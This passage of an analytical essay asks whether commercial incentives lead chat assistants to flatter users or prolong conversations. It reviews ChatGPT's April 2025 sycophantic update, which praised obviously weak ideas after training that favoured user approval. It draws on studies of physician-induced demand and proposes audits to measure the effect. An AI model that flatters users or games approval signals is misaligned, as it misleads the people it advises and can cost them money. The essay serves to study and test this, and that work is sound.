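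OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

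According to the *Times*, staff who looked into the cause concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's early assessment was less definite, suggesting that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to make the model sycophantic. The thumbs-up signal and the other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also did not require a sycophancy test before releasing a model, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

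### How much the episode proves

User approval was part of the reward signal, so training made replies that users liked more common. It also counted in the A/B test, which helped decide which version to release. As far as either account shows, return rates counted only in the A/B test. No one has reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to bring people back or prolong conversations. But a company that uses approval and return rates to choose a model can end up with a flattering one without such training, as happened here when those measures outweighed the objections of the staff whose job was to judge the model's tone.

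The A/B result is better evidence than a simple rise in use would be. Such tests normally assign users to versions at random, so if the four employees are right, HH itself caused more people to return. It is unclear which part of HH did this, because the update changed the model's memory as well as its manner, and people may reasonably return to an assistant that remembers their work. On the tester's checklist, the episode offers good evidence of an incentive and some evidence of influence, but almost no evidence that informed users would have declined the extra visits.

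The episode also does not show that anyone set out to prolong use. People with that as their main aim would probably not have withdrawn a version with such good return rates three days after releasing it. Both accounts fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had measured approval and use, had only an impression of the flattery, and trusted the measurements. OpenAI later called the decision to launch wrong and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

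The public backlash was a fast check on the company, partly because the flattery was so blatant. The user with the cereal café already knew that the idea was bad, but someone with a real business plan often does not know, and might have taken the same answer as good news. The backlash also only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the updates that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so a milder form of the problem remained in the default model.

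### What the companies say, and the goals they set

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the same statement, OpenAI said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful, and that people it helped would want to subscribe for the long term.

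This rules out less than it seems to, because HH had done well on return rates only four months earlier. An assistant could shorten every visit and still bring people back more often than they would choose if fully informed. The statement itself makes OpenAI's commercial interest plain, since the company hopes returning users will subscribe.

That August OpenAI also released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the *Times* that he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

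A company can meet such a goal by attracting new people or fixing faults, and nobody has reported an instruction to make conversations longer or replies more flattering. The goal is also compatible with the August statement, which disclaimed time spent but not return visits. It matters because, a few months after the rollback, managers were again asking teams to increase the kind of number on which HH had done well. The effect on later models would depend on whether the new tests for sycophancy were strict enough to stop another model like HH.

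When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said it would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI might well keep its other promises in the short term, but that the one about time spent looked harder to keep. Someone who had resigned from OpenAI argued in DT Next that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that ads based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

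The promise that ads will not influence answers covers advertisers who want a recommendation, but not a company that wants more places to put ads, so a separate promise about time spent is also needed. Outsiders have had little evidence to check either promise against. In March OpenAI (2026) reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those results reflect how users received the ads, and they would look the same if replies had become a little longer or more encouraging, provided that users liked the replies.

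Anthropic, which makes Claude, took the opposite position in February 2026 in *Claude is a space to think*. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. For example, if a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic thought such incentives tend to expand once they are part of a company's revenue targets. It acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently and that it might one day revisit its own decision.

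The argument is sensible, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. OpenAI had announced its ads only weeks before, and a promise of no ads set Claude apart at little cost to a company that earns its money elsewhere. Anthropic said its revenue came from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and claimed that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That claim is too strong, because a subscription business also benefits when people return often. Anthropic also sells access to its models by the token, so it earns more from longer answers. The statement contains no evidence on whether either interest has affected Claude's training.

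OpenAI has the same interest in metered use, including in its chat products. According to EconoTimes, the company has offered government agencies in California a version of ChatGPT with no monthly fee per user and a 50 per cent discount on usage. Under such terms, each message adds to a bill that the user may never see. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders attribute the company's flat revenue in autumn 2026 to customers not increasing their spending.

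The pressure to sell more has since changed the goals OpenAI sets for its staff. On 3 December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that "time-discounted revenue", expected future revenue converted into its value today, would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, quotes him as adding that OpenAI should resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". According to 凤凰网, Brockman called weekly users a proxy, one step away from revenue, and wanted most projects to aim at a shorter horizon, such as six months.

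The new measure could shorten or lengthen conversations. Brockman tied revenue to using computing power efficiently, and a free chat that leads to no sale uses computing power without bringing in revenue. But a chat that leads to an upgrade or a click on an ad becomes more attractive to the team responsible for it. The six-month horizon may matter more than either effect. OpenAI lost users' goodwill within two days over blatant flattery, but people who spend a year on a weak idea with an assistant's encouragement will not begin to complain until long after the project that led to that encouragement has been judged a success.

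## Testing with changes in pay

Incentives rarely change while everything else stays the same. Testing whether an incentive raises use therefore requires an identification strategy, a research design that separates the incentive's effect from other causes of higher use. Health economists have used several to study doctors, and one of the best known turned out to indicate inducement where there was almost none.

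### A method that found induced childbirths

Places with more surgeons have more operations, but this is weak evidence that surgeons create demand, because they may settle where many people already want surgery. Victor Fuchs tried to address this problem in 1978 with a method called two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts how many surgeons an area will have, using features that attract surgeons but supposedly do not affect demand for surgery. The second stage relates the number of operations to that prediction instead of to the actual number of surgeons. As Gruber and Owings explain, the features included average wages and how many people lived in or near cities. A 1986 study by Cromwell and Mitchell used a similar approach and found an effect about a third as large as Fuchs's.

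Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, applied the method to births. Obstetricians can influence how a woman gives birth, but they have almost no influence on whether she has a baby, so a sound method should have found almost no effect. The method instead indicated that more obstetricians led to more births. This was a placebo test, which runs the same analysis where no effect should exist to check whether it produces one anyway.

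They traced the false result to at least two faults. One was that the first stage was not identified, meaning it had no variable that affected the supply of doctors without also being tied to demand. For example, a growing suburb may attract both obstetricians and young couples. Similarly, high wages may attract surgeons to an area whose residents also have better insurance. The predicted number of doctors then still reflects some of the demand that the first stage was supposed to remove.

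The analysis also mishandled patients who cross borders. Suppose two neighbouring counties each have 100 mothers, and each mother has one baby. All the obstetricians work in the first county, and half the mothers from the second travel there to give birth. Hospital records will show 150 births in the first county and 50 in the second, although nobody has had an extra child.

Comparing ad-funded chat assistants with subscription-funded ones would have two faults. People who enjoy long chats may prefer a free product, and one person may use two assistants, taking quick questions to one and long projects to the other. A better test would use a change in pay that customers did not cause.

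### What obstetricians did when births fell

Births per 100 Americans fell from 1.84 in 1970 to 1.59 in 1982, a drop of 13.5 per cent. Obstetricians earned about half their income from obstetrics, so Gruber and Owings estimate that the drop would have cut the doctors' income by nearly 7 per cent if they had not changed how they worked. Over the same years caesareans, which paid better, rose from 5.5 per cent of births to more than 18 per cent.

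The national figures alone cannot show that falling fertility caused the rise in caesareans, because hospitals were also adopting electronic monitors that detect fetal distress and doctors were worried about lawsuits. *Is there evidence against the induced demand hypothesis?* (2002) notes that both rates later fell together, with American fertility down 10.1 per cent and the caesarean rate down 13.3 per cent between 1989 and 1996, and examines the growth of managed care as a possible explanation.

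Gruber and Owings therefore compared changes within states, using hospital records of more than 250,000 births. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between states and of any trend that affected the whole country equally. In North Carolina, for instance, fertility fell until 1976 and then stayed flat, whereas in Kansas it fell faster, recovered, and by 1982 was higher than in 1970. If obstetricians perform more caesareans when they lose income, those in North Carolina had more reason to do so in the early 1980s than those in Kansas.

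*Mind the information gap* (Ma, Norton and Lee, 2011) repeats the usual summary of the result, that a 10 per cent fall in fertility went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the caesarean rate. At that rate, a 13.5 per cent fall implies a rise of about 0.8 points. The caesarean rate rose by about 13 points, so falling fertility explains roughly 6 per cent of the increase. The 1994 working paper by Gruber and Owings has a larger estimate, 0.97 points for each 10 per cent fall, and attributes to fertility 1.45 points of a 9.1-point rise in first-time caesareans, or 16 per cent. On either estimate, most of the increase had other causes.

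Their best evidence that money was involved comes from comparing patients by insurance. A caesarean brought in the most extra money from privately insured patients and the least from uninsured ones, who often could not pay. After adjusting for complications, a 10 per cent fall in fertility was associated with a rise in the caesarean rate of 1.1 percentage points among the privately insured and 0.27 points among the uninsured. The link was about as strong when fertility was rising as when it was falling.

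The adjustment for complications has its own weakness. As fertility fell, doctors recorded more distress in mothers and fetuses. Births may have become riskier, or doctors may have been writing down reasons for operations they already wanted to perform. A tester who adjusted for an assistant's own reports of how much help each task had required would have the same problem.

The extra operations added little to doctors' incomes. A 10 per cent fall in births cost an obstetrician about 5 per cent of income. For a doctor who delivered 168 babies a year, a one-percentage-point rise in the caesarean rate meant 1.68 extra operations. These brought in $943 at 1989 prices, or about 0.5 per cent of income, so the typical doctor recovered only a tenth of the loss. A clear response to an incentive can add little to the seller's income and account for little of the overall trend.

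### Did the mothers ask for it?

Gruber and Owings could not see whether the doctor had proposed the caesarean or the mother had requested it. Families who have fewer children may worry more about each birth and prefer surgery. Falling fertility would then raise the caesarean rate without any inducement by doctors. The weaker link among uninsured mothers does not rule out this explanation, because they would have had to pay for the operation themselves.

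Taiwan's national health insurance recorded medically indicated and requested caesareans separately. It paid the full fee for a medically indicated caesarean but only the vaginal-birth fee for a requested one, and the mother paid the difference. In a large hospital around 2000, the fee was NT$32,330 for a caesarean and NT$17,420 for a vaginal birth. Between 1996 and 2004, births fell from 54 to 34 a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49. *Declining fertility and use of Cesarian delivery*, which covers all single-baby births in those years, found that the decline made requested caesareans more likely but had no such effect on medically indicated ones.

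That result counts against inducement if doctors labelled the operations correctly. They had a reason to mislabel them, because calling a requested caesarean medically necessary saved the patient money. However, the insurer audited claims, and the fine for a false one was 100 times the amount claimed. Requested caesareans were also rare, at 1 to 3 per cent of births, so they could explain only a small change in the overall rate.

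Ma and colleagues used the same records to ask whether obstetricians short of work performed more caesareans on women who knew less about medicine. They compared women who were doctors or doctors' relatives with other women and found no sign of this. But hospital stays to delay early labour were more common where there were more obstetricians per birth, whatever the woman's background. This treatment is of doubtful benefit and is largely left to the doctor's judgement. Both findings call for some caution because the article prints the same six coefficients in its tables on caesareans and hospital stays, and one set is probably a copying error. Still, a seller who does not induce more demand for one service may do so for another, so someone testing a chat assistant should count return visits as well as messages.

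### What doctors did when fees changed

Falling fertility changed doctors' incomes but not their fees. Other studies use changes in fees, which more closely resemble a chat company starting to earn money from replies that used to earn nothing.

Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin studied Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, whose fees differ from state to state. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* (1999) reports their estimate that the caesarean rate rose by 3.9 per cent for each extra $100 in the fee. They also concluded that Medicaid's smaller extra payment for caesareans explained between half and three quarters of the gap between its caesarean rate and that of private insurers.

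Grant (2009), in *Physician financial incentives and cesarean delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and statistical model. The original had accidentally left out some births, but the larger problem was that if a state raised its fee while its caesarean rate was already rising, the analysis would attribute the rise to the fee. After Grant corrected both problems, an extra $1,000 per caesarean raised the rate by about one percentage point, a quarter of the original estimate.

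One insurance plan removed the premium by paying the same for vaginal and caesarean births, which changed their relative price by 21 per cent. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (1996) compared the 12 months before and after, a total of 11,767 deliveries. The caesarean rate fell by 0.7 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance, and even that drop apparently came from the departure of doctors who had handled few of the plan's births, rather than from doctors changing how they practised.

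*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) reports the largest response. Medicare, which covers older Americans, sets a national fee for each service and adjusts it for local costs such as rents and wages. In 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89. Where a merger joined a city to the surrounding countryside, fees generally rose for rural doctors and fell for urban ones. The reasons for these changes were administrative and had little to do with the health of local patients.

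Clemens and Gottlieb found that a 2 per cent rise in fees led to about 3 per cent more care. They had estimated 5 per cent in an earlier draft, so the figure depends somewhat on the analysis. Elective care, such as cataract surgery, responded much more than dialysis or cancer procedures. The response took several years to develop, and it came mostly from more intensive services, since the number of services hardly changed.

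This need not be induced demand, because higher fees might have paid for care that patients wanted and had not been getting. Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant effect on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays among patients with heart disease. But their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and some patients may value a treatment that prevents none of these.

A test of chat assistants could borrow several details from this study. The effect of a new incentive should be easiest to find in conversations with no obvious stopping point, such as those about business ideas. The test should run for a year or more and record both the number and length of replies.

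### The arrival of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI made a change that can be used for this kind of test when it introduced ads to ChatGPT country by country and only on its cheaper plans. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements, with two exceptions. TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Go Live in Canada, Australia, and New Zealand* reports the April date from the company's release notes, and PPC Land (2026) takes the June date from a post by an OpenAI executive.

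| Date in 2026 | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | United States | OpenAI announces the ads and starts selling its Go plan there |
| 9 February | United States | Ads begin |
| 16 April | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Release notes say that ads are rolling out |
| 6 June | United Kingdom | An OpenAI executive says that ads are active |
| 11 August | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea | OpenAI says that ads have launched |

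The British dates are two months apart, perhaps because OpenAI counted the first weeks as a pilot. A careful tester would leave June to August out of the British figures, or find out when users there first saw ads. OpenAI said ads were available in more than 40 countries by 31 August, but did not give a starting date for each.

Only the Free and Go plans carry ads, and OpenAI keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. The US test began with logged-in users, but by May advertisers could also reach logged-out users in the country, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Logged-out users are hard to include in a study because nobody can reliably track them from month to month.

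### Calculating the effect

The natural design is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to a new incentive with the change in an unexposed group. For the American launch, it would work as follows.

1. Choose the outcome before looking at the data. Messages per session is an obvious one, and the number of sessions per week should accompany it.
2. Put adults on the Free and Go plans in the exposed group and adults on Plus in the comparison group, according to the plan each person had before the announcement of 16 January.
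3. Record the outcome for several months before that date and several months after 9 February. Leave out the weeks in between, when people already knew that ads were coming.
4. Subtract each group's earlier average from its later one.
5. Subtract the comparison group's change from the exposed group's change.

Some invented figures show the calculation.

| Plans | Messages per session before | After | Change |
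|---|---|---|---|
| With ads (Free and Go) | 10.0 | 11.2 | +1.2 |
| Without ads (Plus) | 12.0 | 12.7 | +0.7 |
| Difference | | | +0.5 |

Sessions became 1.2 messages longer on the plans with ads and 0.7 messages longer where there were no ads. The increase without ads may have happened because the assistant could do more. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 extra messages per session to attribute to the ads, whereas a tester who looked only at the plans with ads would attribute all 1.2 to them.

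The estimate assumes that without ads both groups would have changed by the same amount. Data from the months before the launch can help check this. If sessions on the cheaper plans had already been growing by 0.3 messages more than Plus sessions over each period of the same length, only 0.2 of the 0.5-message difference would be new. The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in messages or percentages. Plus sessions grew by about 6 per cent, and the same percentage growth would have taken sessions on the cheaper plans from 10.0 to 10.6 messages, making the effect about 0.6. A tester should therefore choose the measure in advance.

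A placebo test can use conversations on topics where OpenAI does not allow ads. Suppose sessions on those topics went from 8.0 to 8.7 messages on the plans with ads and from 9.0 to 9.6 on Plus. The increases are 0.7 and 0.6, a difference of only 0.1. This suggests that the 0.5 difference on other topics was related to ads, and subtracting the 0.1 gives a more cautious estimate of 0.4.

If the difference on the barred topics were also 0.5, the ads on the screen could hardly be the cause. Users on the cheaper plans may have been changing their habits for some unrelated reason, or OpenAI may have made the assistant on those plans encourage longer conversations, including those about health. The placebo test cannot separate these explanations, so barred topics work well as a placebo for the display of ads but poorly for the change in the assistant's behavior that the tester is looking for.

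### What could go wrong

The most serious difficulty is that a single model may serve every plan. If OpenAI tuned that model with advertising in mind, Plus users, the comparison group, would get the same altered replies as everyone else. In the invented example, the whole rise of 0.7 messages on Plus might come from such tuning. The true effect on the cheaper plans would then be 1.2 messages, and subtracting the rise on Plus would remove more than half of it. Clemens and Gottlieb had a similar difficulty because they could not measure precisely whether doctors who changed their habits for Medicare patients also treated private patients differently.

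Finding no difference would therefore provide little evidence about whether advertising had changed the model. The design is better at detecting the effects of things that can differ between plans, such as ads, message limits and the standing instructions given to the model. Comparing free users in two countries does not solve the problem if both countries use the same model. Another company's ad-free assistant would be a better comparison in this respect, but that company will have been releasing new models on its own schedule.

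Ads can also change what people do even when the replies stay the same. Someone planning a week of dinners might see an ad for a meal kit and ask whether it is good value, which adds a message. Someone else might click the ad and leave. The assistant's advice prompted neither action, so neither is induced demand as defined here. OpenAI could measure the effect of showing ads by withholding them from a random group of free users who otherwise get the same service. To find out whether the advice has changed, a tester has to read the replies and check, for example, whether more of them end in a teaser.

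Users choose their own plans, and ads give them a new reason to switch. If nine free users send 9 messages per session and a tenth sends 19, their average is 10. If the tenth then pays for Plus to avoid the ads, the free plan's average drops to 9, although nobody has changed how they use the assistant. The second step therefore keeps people in their original groups. But anyone who switches no longer sees ads, so the estimate measures the effect of introducing ads to a plan, not the effect of seeing them.

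Free users can also turn the ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Those who do may stop sooner only because they have reached the limit. Excluding them would not solve this problem, since people who dislike ads enough to accept the limit probably differ from other users. A tester should keep them in the main estimate and report separately how many sessions ended at a limit.

Changes to the product may coincide with the ads, much as rising fees coincided with rising caesarean rates in the data Grant re-examined. For example, the Go plan, with its higher message limits, went on sale in the United States on the day OpenAI announced the ads. A new model does not bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally, but it does if paying customers receive it first or use it for different work. The staggered ad launch dates help separate the effect of ads from the effect of such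 changes. A model released worldwide in February could explain longer sessions in the United States that month, but it could not easily explain a similar rise among Canadian users that began only in April. The dates help less after the summer, because few large markets remain without ads.

The start of the incentive is also uncertain. A company may begin to value longer conversations while it is still planning to sell ads, in which case some of the effect would fall in the "before" period. If product teams respond as slowly as Medicare's doctors did, much of the effect will appear only after several years.

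Even if an estimate of 0.5 were exactly right, a tester still wouldn't know whether informed users would have declined the extra half message. To find out, the tester could sample the longer sessions and have people who know the subject judge whether the additional replies were worth the user's time.

This test requires records of each session's date, plan, country, topic and length, and only OpenAI has them in full. Outsiders could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, but they would need a great many. Suppose the number of messages per session has a standard deviation of 12, which is plausible if most sessions are short and a few are very long. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 messages per session, a study would need about 18,000 sessions in each group in each period, or 72,000 in all. It would need even more because sessions by the same person tend to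 be alike.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. On 31 August OpenAI said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" throughout the rollout, but it gave no figures on conversation length.

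## Testing with scripted users and well-informed users

Two kinds of study come closer than studies of pay changes to showing what informed users would have chosen. Audit studies send trained or scripted customers with a known need to real suppliers for advice, so the testers know the right answer before they ask. Other studies compare ordinary customers with customers who can judge the advice for themselves.

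### Test patients in Beijing and Zurich

Doctors in Chinese hospitals could often profit when patients bought drugs from the hospital's own pharmacy. Currie, Lin and Meng tested whether this led doctors to overprescribe antibiotics. They sent test patients with the symptoms of a viral sore throat, which does not call for antibiotics. Some said they would buy their medicine at the hospital, and others said they would buy it elsewhere. The review *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports that removing the doctor's profit cut the share of visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription from 85 to 14 per cent.

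Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, also varied whether the patient was insured. Doctors might prescribe more to insured patients because those patients can afford it, whether the motive is greed or kindness. Kind doctors would prescribe more even if the patient planned to buy the drugs elsewhere.

In the summer of 2010, Lu and an assistant made 196 visits to Beijing hospitals, posing as relatives of a man in another region. People in China commonly see doctors on a relative's behalf. One of their two invented patients had high blood sugar and high blood pressure, which needed drugs. He also had raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but medical guidelines advise against drugs at his level. They randomized whether they told each doctor that the patient had government insurance, and whether they said he wanted to get his drugs from the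 hospital or from a shop near his home. The table gives the share of doctors who prescribed the unneeded triglyceride drug.

| | Doctor could profit | Doctor could not profit |
|---|---|---|
| Insured patient | 64% | 28% |
| Uninsured patient | 40% | 40% |

When doctors could profit, they also wrote prescriptions that cost 43 per cent more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. When they could not, insurance made little difference to the cost of the drugs patients needed. This suggests that the doctors were motivated by profit rather than kindness. Profit made no difference to the unneeded prescriptions for uninsured patients, perhaps because doctors feared that an expensive prescription would lose the sale. Chat users on a flat fee are more like the insured patients.

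Testers can learn just as much from the doctors who had nothing to gain. Between 28 and 40 per cent of them prescribed the drug anyway, perhaps out of habit or by mistake. If Lu had visited only doctors who could profit, it would have been easy to blame money for the whole 64 per cent. Each figure in the table rests on only 25 visits, so the gap of 36 points between 64 and 28 per cent is uncertain by about 26 points in either direction. Lu also made about half the visits in person, knowing what the experiment was meant to test.

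Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to 180 dentists in Zurich with the same X-ray each time. He had a shallow spot of decay in the enamel of one tooth. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four dentists who helped design the test agreed. Of the 180 dentists, 50 (28 per cent) recommended treatment he did not need. They each proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

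Dentists with more free time recommended more unnecessary work. The chance of a bad recommendation was more than one percentage point lower for each extra day's wait for an appointment. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference. The link with free time may not be causal, because dentists who overtreat may lose patients and so have more free time.

In some visits the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website for another opinion. This had no significant effect, which is surprising because knowledge did protect patients in China. For *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang sent pairs of test patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor, and one of each pair asked a question that revealed some knowledge of antibiotics. Gottschalk and colleagues report that this question lowered the prescription rate from 64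 to 39 per cent. They point out that anyone can learn that antibiotics don't help with flu, whereas advice about a tooth depends on examining it. Similarly, a chat user who only asks for an honest opinion may get less protection than one who knows how often subscription businesses fail.

In all of these studies, the test patients received a recommendation that nobody had to act on, so an audit measures only the advice given. Finding out whether people follow the advice requires experiments on their decisions or studies of real advice logs.

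### When the patient is a doctor

Well-informed customers' own choices can serve as the benchmark. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) matched the names of mothers in California's birth records with the state's register of doctors. It found that the mother was a doctor in 3,286 of about 582,500 first births to couples with at least one college degree.

They summarise the result by saying that doctors were about 10 per cent less likely to have a caesarean, and that only a quarter of this difference arose because doctors chose different hospitals or obstetricians. Their detailed estimates vary with the type of operation. Doctors had 7 per cent fewer caesareans overall and 11 per cent fewer unscheduled ones, which obstetricians decide on after labour has begun. Among women in the same hospital, the 11 per cent difference fell to 9 per cent. Unscheduled operations accounted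 for the whole difference, and guidelines are vaguest during labour, when a patient also has the least chance to get a second opinion.

Doctors might simply dislike surgery, so Johnson and Rehavi also looked at hospitals with the opposite incentive. These were run by a health maintenance organization (HMO) in California, an insurer that also organises its members' care. It paid 95 per cent of its doctors a salary and offered medical groups extra money if they stayed under budget. Because the HMO owned the hospitals, a caesarean cost it money instead of bringing in fees.

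After adjusting for differences between patients, mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate about 5 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both places. They had fewer caesareans than other mothers in hospitals where the operation was profitable, and more in the HMO's hospitals, where it was not. If doctors had a general dislike of surgery, they would have had fewer caesareans than other mothers in both places.

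The paper explains this with a model in which an obstetrician does not know whether a patient is informed, but puts the chance at p. Informed patients refuse surgery they don't need and resent the advice, while the others accept whatever the obstetrician recommends. In the simplest version, with medical need and profit measured on a common scale, the obstetrician lowers the bar for recommending a caesarean by

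(1 − p)π/2p

where π is the extra profit from the operation. If p is 0.5, the bar falls by half of π, but if p is 0.9 it falls by only an eighteenth of π. In the HMO's hospitals π is negative, so the bar rises and uninformed patients get too few caesareans.

Some evidence suggests that too few cesareans can cause harm. Among mothers who were not doctors, tears were 3.4 percentage points more common in the HMO's hospitals, and heavy bleeding was 1.8 points more common. Doctors who gave birth there did not have the increase in heavy bleeding. Comparing ordinary users with well-informed ones could likewise reveal whether an assistant ends conversations too early to save computing costs.

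Johnson and Rehavi cannot rule out that obstetricians take more care with patients who are fellow doctors. But among doctors giving birth in Texas, caesarean rates were lowest for those whose specialties were most relevant to childbirth, and professional courtesy should have helped an eye specialist just as much. However, Ma and colleagues found no similar result for caesareans in Taiwan.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Cesarean Sections* (Costa-Ramón, Kortelainen and colleagues, 2019), the incentive was time off instead of money. The study examined 392,560 first births in Finland's public hospitals, 14.5 per cent of which ended in an unplanned caesarean. During the day shift before a weekend or public holiday, the rate was 1.5 percentage points higher than expected. Doctors on those shifts also recorded more cases of slow or obstructed labour, a diagnosis that leaves much to their judgement.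 They did not carry out more of the tests used when a fetus may be in distress.

For mothers who were themselves doctors, nurses or midwives, the estimate was a fall of 0.3 points. But there were only about 22,500 of them, and the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 2.1, which includes the 1.5-point rise in the full sample. The result fits the Californian one, but it is weak evidence that medical knowledge protected these mothers.

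A tester could have experienced restaurant owners and first-time founders work on the same café plan with a chat assistant, and see which group stops sooner. Using one plan prevents the experienced group from bringing better ideas. The owners may still be busier or less patient, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a version of the assistant whose training did not reward engagement. If the gap is just as large with that version, the incentive probably did not cause it.

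### A protocol for auditing an assistant

Most testers will find scripted users cheaper than recruiting restaurant owners. An audit of advice on weak ideas could proceed as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred ideas from several fields, with their remaining costs and whatever evidence exists about their prospects. Some weak ideas can be sound plans with a fatal flaw added, such as a delivery cost higher than the selling price. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of mathematical proofs, does something similar by turning true theorems into plausible false ones.
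2. Have several experts rate each idea without seeing the assistant's replies or knowing who proposed it. They should estimate the chance of success, the benefit and the remaining cost, and list the serious objections. Their figures show which ideas are weak.
3. Write a scripted user who talks to the assistant for ten turns or more, shows enthusiasm, and objects politely to criticism. Flattery that is absent from the first reply may appear once the user pushes back.
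4. Present each idea in some conversations as the user's own and in others as a stranger's, changing nothing else.
5. Include strong ideas. Otherwise an assistant that tells everyone to give up would get a perfect score.
6. Run everything on at least two versions of the assistant that differ only in the incentive.
7. Score the final verdict, the share of the experts' objections that the assistant failed to mention, whether and when it advised stopping, and how often it offered further work.

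An assistant can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. For example, it may call a plan risky but omit the fatal objection, then offer to draft a letter to investors. The tester should also count offers to test a doubtful idea separately from offers to build on it, such as designing a logo, because an informed user might gladly accept a small test.

A developer can vary the incentive by training two copies of a model, one with engagement in its reward signal and one without, preferably several times because training runs differ by chance. Outsiders can do this with open models. With a commercial model, they can usually change only the standing instructions (the system prompt). One version might define success as the user coming back tomorrow, and another as the user making a good decision. This shows how the assistant responds to such instructions, but not whether its developer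 has ever used them.

Flattery in a single model is weak evidence about incentives, because it may come from another part of the model's training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers, they already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after preference training. Someone who tested only the finished models could easily have blamed preference training for flattery that was mostly there before it. Larger models, or rewards based on return visits, might give a different result.

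### An invented result

Suppose a developer presents 200 weak ideas to each of two copies of a model, always as the user's own. The copy trained partly on return visits endorses 60 per cent of them, and the other copy endorses 35 per cent. The gap is 25 points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 points either way. The true gap is therefore probably between 15 and 35 points, which is hard to put down to chance.

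This calculation treats the 200 conversations with each copy as independent. If the developer had used 40 ideas in five wordings each, and the wording never changed the verdict, each copy would have only 40 independent results. The margin would be about 21 points, and the same gap would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Suppose that when the same ideas belong to a stranger, the copy with the incentive endorses 38 per cent of them and the copy without it endorses 33 per cent. The incentive has then added 5 points for strangers' ideas and 25 for the user's own. The 20-point difference, give or take about 13, looks like flattery. If the incentive had added 25 points in both cases, it would have made the assistant worse at judging ideas without making it flatter anyone, and users who trusted it would still have lost money.

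Counting the strong ideas can change the conclusion. Suppose that every weak idea loses $1,000 in expectation, every strong one gains $1,000, and users do whatever the assistant advises. The engagement-trained copy endorses 90 per cent of the strong ideas, while the other copy is overly pessimistic and endorses only half. With 100 ideas of each kind, users gain $30,000 with the engagement-trained copy (90 strong ideas minus 60 weak ones) and only $15,000 with the pessimistic copy (50 minus 35). With 150 weak ideas and 50 strong ones, users lose $45,000 with the first copy and $27,500 with the second. The developer therefore needs to estimate what share of real users' ideas are weak before deciding which copy serves them better.

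### How an audit can go wrong

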